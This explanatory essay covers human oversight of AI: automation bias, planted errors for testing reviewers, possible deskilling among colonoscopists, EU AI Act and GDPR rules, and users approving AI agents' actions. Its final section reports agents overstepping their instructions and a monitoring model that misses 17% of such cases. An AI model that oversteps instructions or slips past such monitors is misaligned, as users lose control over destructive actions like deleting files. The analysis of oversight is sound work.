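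Making people think before they see an AI's answer helps them catch its mistakes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs in which people had to decide first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. People relied less on wrong answers under these designs than when the AI simply showed its answer with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. In the clinic, a dermatologist who makes her own decision on every lesion before seeing the classifier's is doing the whole job herself, so the classifier may improve her decisions but saves her no time.

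### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

People are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

A reviewer of a good classifier is in the second situation, and improving the classifier makes the situation worse. Suppose the clinic installs a version that gets only 2 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and the reviewer catches 40% of the mistakes instead of 60% because she now sees so few. If she still overturned 3% of correct decisions, the number of errors per 1,000 decisions would rise from 2 to about 31. She would probably overturn fewer as she came to expect no mistakes, which would limit the damage, but a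 reviewer who approves nearly everything adds very little for her salary.

Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The clinic could add some deliberately wrong decisions to the reviewer's queue and withdraw them before they reached a patient. This would keep her alert and, perhaps more usefully, measure how many errors she catches, which few organisations know about their reviewers.

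The measurement needs a fair number of planted errors. If she caught 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she caught 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who reliably spots an obvious melanoma labelled "do not refer" may still miss pale ones. And if she learns that the queue contains many planted errors, she may start overturning more correct decisions, so the clinic would have to measure that too.

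### Losing the ability to check

An overseer who works with a model every day may gradually become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without the software after they had got used to it.

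Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI software with 648 from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed them, all without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the central estimate is right, about 60 in every 1,000 patients went home with an adenoma that a doctor would have found a few months earlier.

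But the researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the season, a general trend or a different mix of patients could explain the result. If the later patients were younger, for example, fewer of them would have had adenomas. The association remained after a statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could cover only the differences the researchers had recorded. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

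Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have been trying less hard, a possibility an expert raised in comments published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. Levartovsky and Kopylov's published reply to the study drew on Lyell and Coiera's work on automation bias. Practice is the remedy for lost skill, but reduced effort calls for something like the planted errors.

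Researchers elsewhere found that detection did not decline after AI was introduced. They saw no evidence of deskilling but agreed that only large, long-term studies could settle the question. For now, deskilling from AI is a plausible risk supported by one worrying result.

The arrangements may also differ in how much practice they give the dermatologist. Under deferral, she makes her own decisions on hard lesions every day but rarely sees an ordinary one. In a centaur team she sees every lesion, but always with the model's answer available. A clinic that wants her to take over when the software fails could have her work without it one morning a week and compare her results over time.

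### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses several of these problems by name. Under Article 14, providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and in many medical devices, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
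- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

This covers the first three premises reasonably well on paper. The provision on automation bias looks weakest, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still accept a wrong suggestion. The article also leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. It sets no minimum share of errors an overseer must catch and doesn't require anyone to measure that share.

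The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is more concrete. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 16% of false matches get past both. If both are fooled by the same lookalikes, the figure could be as high as 40%, in which case the second checker would catch nothing that the first missed.

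Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The text seems unchanged, since the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which covers changes up to 27 July 2026, shows no amendments to it.

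The clinic's classifier would probably count as a medical device, so its provider would have until August 2028 to comply. The rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

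Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

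The word "solely" makes the choice of arrangement legally important. A classifier trained by active learning and a centaur model both decide automatically, because the dermatologist's labels or recorded judgements concern other patients. Under deferral, only the patients whose lesions reach the dermatologist get a human decision. A reviewer who approves everything might not be enough to make a decision human either. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a bank can't always avoid the article by having an employee sign the letter.

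The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their position on the package but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. The existing article remains in force until the two agree on a final text.

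### Whether such rules do more harm than good

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that these policies can make matters worse. Green examined 41 of them and found two flaws. First, people can't reliably do what the policies ask, for reasons that decades of research on automation bias have shown. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency that would never let a crude risk score decide who goes to jail may feel comfortable using one if a judge has the final say, even if nobody has checked that judges can spot the bad scores.

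The overseer, as the nearest human operator, can then take the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a *moral crumple zone* because it protects the system and the company that made it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Suppose the clinic gives the dermatologist two hours to sign off the 390 patients whom the classifier would send home, or about 18 seconds each. She would fully meet the fourth premise but barely meet the third. If one of those patients turns out to have a melanoma, the dermatologist's signature will be in the file, and the clinic can truthfully say that a specialist approved the decision.

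Green proposes instead to move the scrutiny from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then get to review the plan before the agency could adopt it.

Defenders of oversight accept much of the evidence but draw a milder conclusion. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, enough self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The first two conditions are close to the premises about stopping and recognising mistakes. The last two cover other ways oversight can fail, since a tired reviewer may lack self-control and one whose bonus depends on speed may lack the right intentions.

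The expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that one might not care whether doctors put in less effort if AI finds more cancers, but that an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Green accepts human oversight when evidence supports it, and Sterz and colleagues don't defend having a reviewer sign off every 18 seconds. They still disagree, mostly about who must prove whether oversight works. If an agency may assume that it works until shown otherwise, failures may stay hidden for years, especially since automation often leaves no record of its mistakes. Green's rule would delay some useful systems while agencies gathered evidence, but the test can be simple. In the review example, a few hundred decisions with known answers would show that the reviewer was doing more harm than good.

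### Approving what an agent does

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they edit a file, run a command or send a message. This makes the person a gate, one of the strongest positions in the table.

Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful. A user who refuses all of those, plus another 5% that are harmless, would have an approval rate of 93%. A user who refuses 7% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but would approve about 93% of the harmful requests.

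A single request can also be hard to judge. A command to delete a folder may be routine tidying or may destroy a month's work, depending on what is in the folder and whether a copy exists. The user may have handed the task to an agent so that she wouldn't have to keep track of those details.

As they gain experience, many users seem to move from approving each of an AI agent's actions to watching it work and stepping in. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) compared with 5% for new users.

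This may be a sensible use of their attention, and the higher rate of interruptions suggests that they are still watching. But the people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may differ from those who try it a few times, so the figures don't show that experience causes the change. An interruption can also come too late, because an agent can do a lot of damage in one long turn. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

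The agent can also stop and ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions help when the agent is unsure what the user wants but, as with deferral, not when it is confidently wrong.

People might consider each request more carefully if agents asked less often. In the same research, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked permission only for those, a person would face about 8 requests in every 1,000 actions. But the software would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a series of small reversible steps can still add up to a mess that takes days to undo.

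Limiting what the agent can reach also reduces the number of permission requests. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections cut them by 84% in Anthropic's own use. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, even when no one is paying attention.

The auto mode that Anthropic introduced in 2026 hands most approvals to a second model, which checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 actions overstepped, the second model would let through 3 or 4 of them and block about 4 harmless ones. That is far better than the clinic's imaginary reviewer, though the two jobs are very different.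 The user no longer sees most of the actions she would once have approved, but she still has to answer to the client if the agent deletes the client's files.
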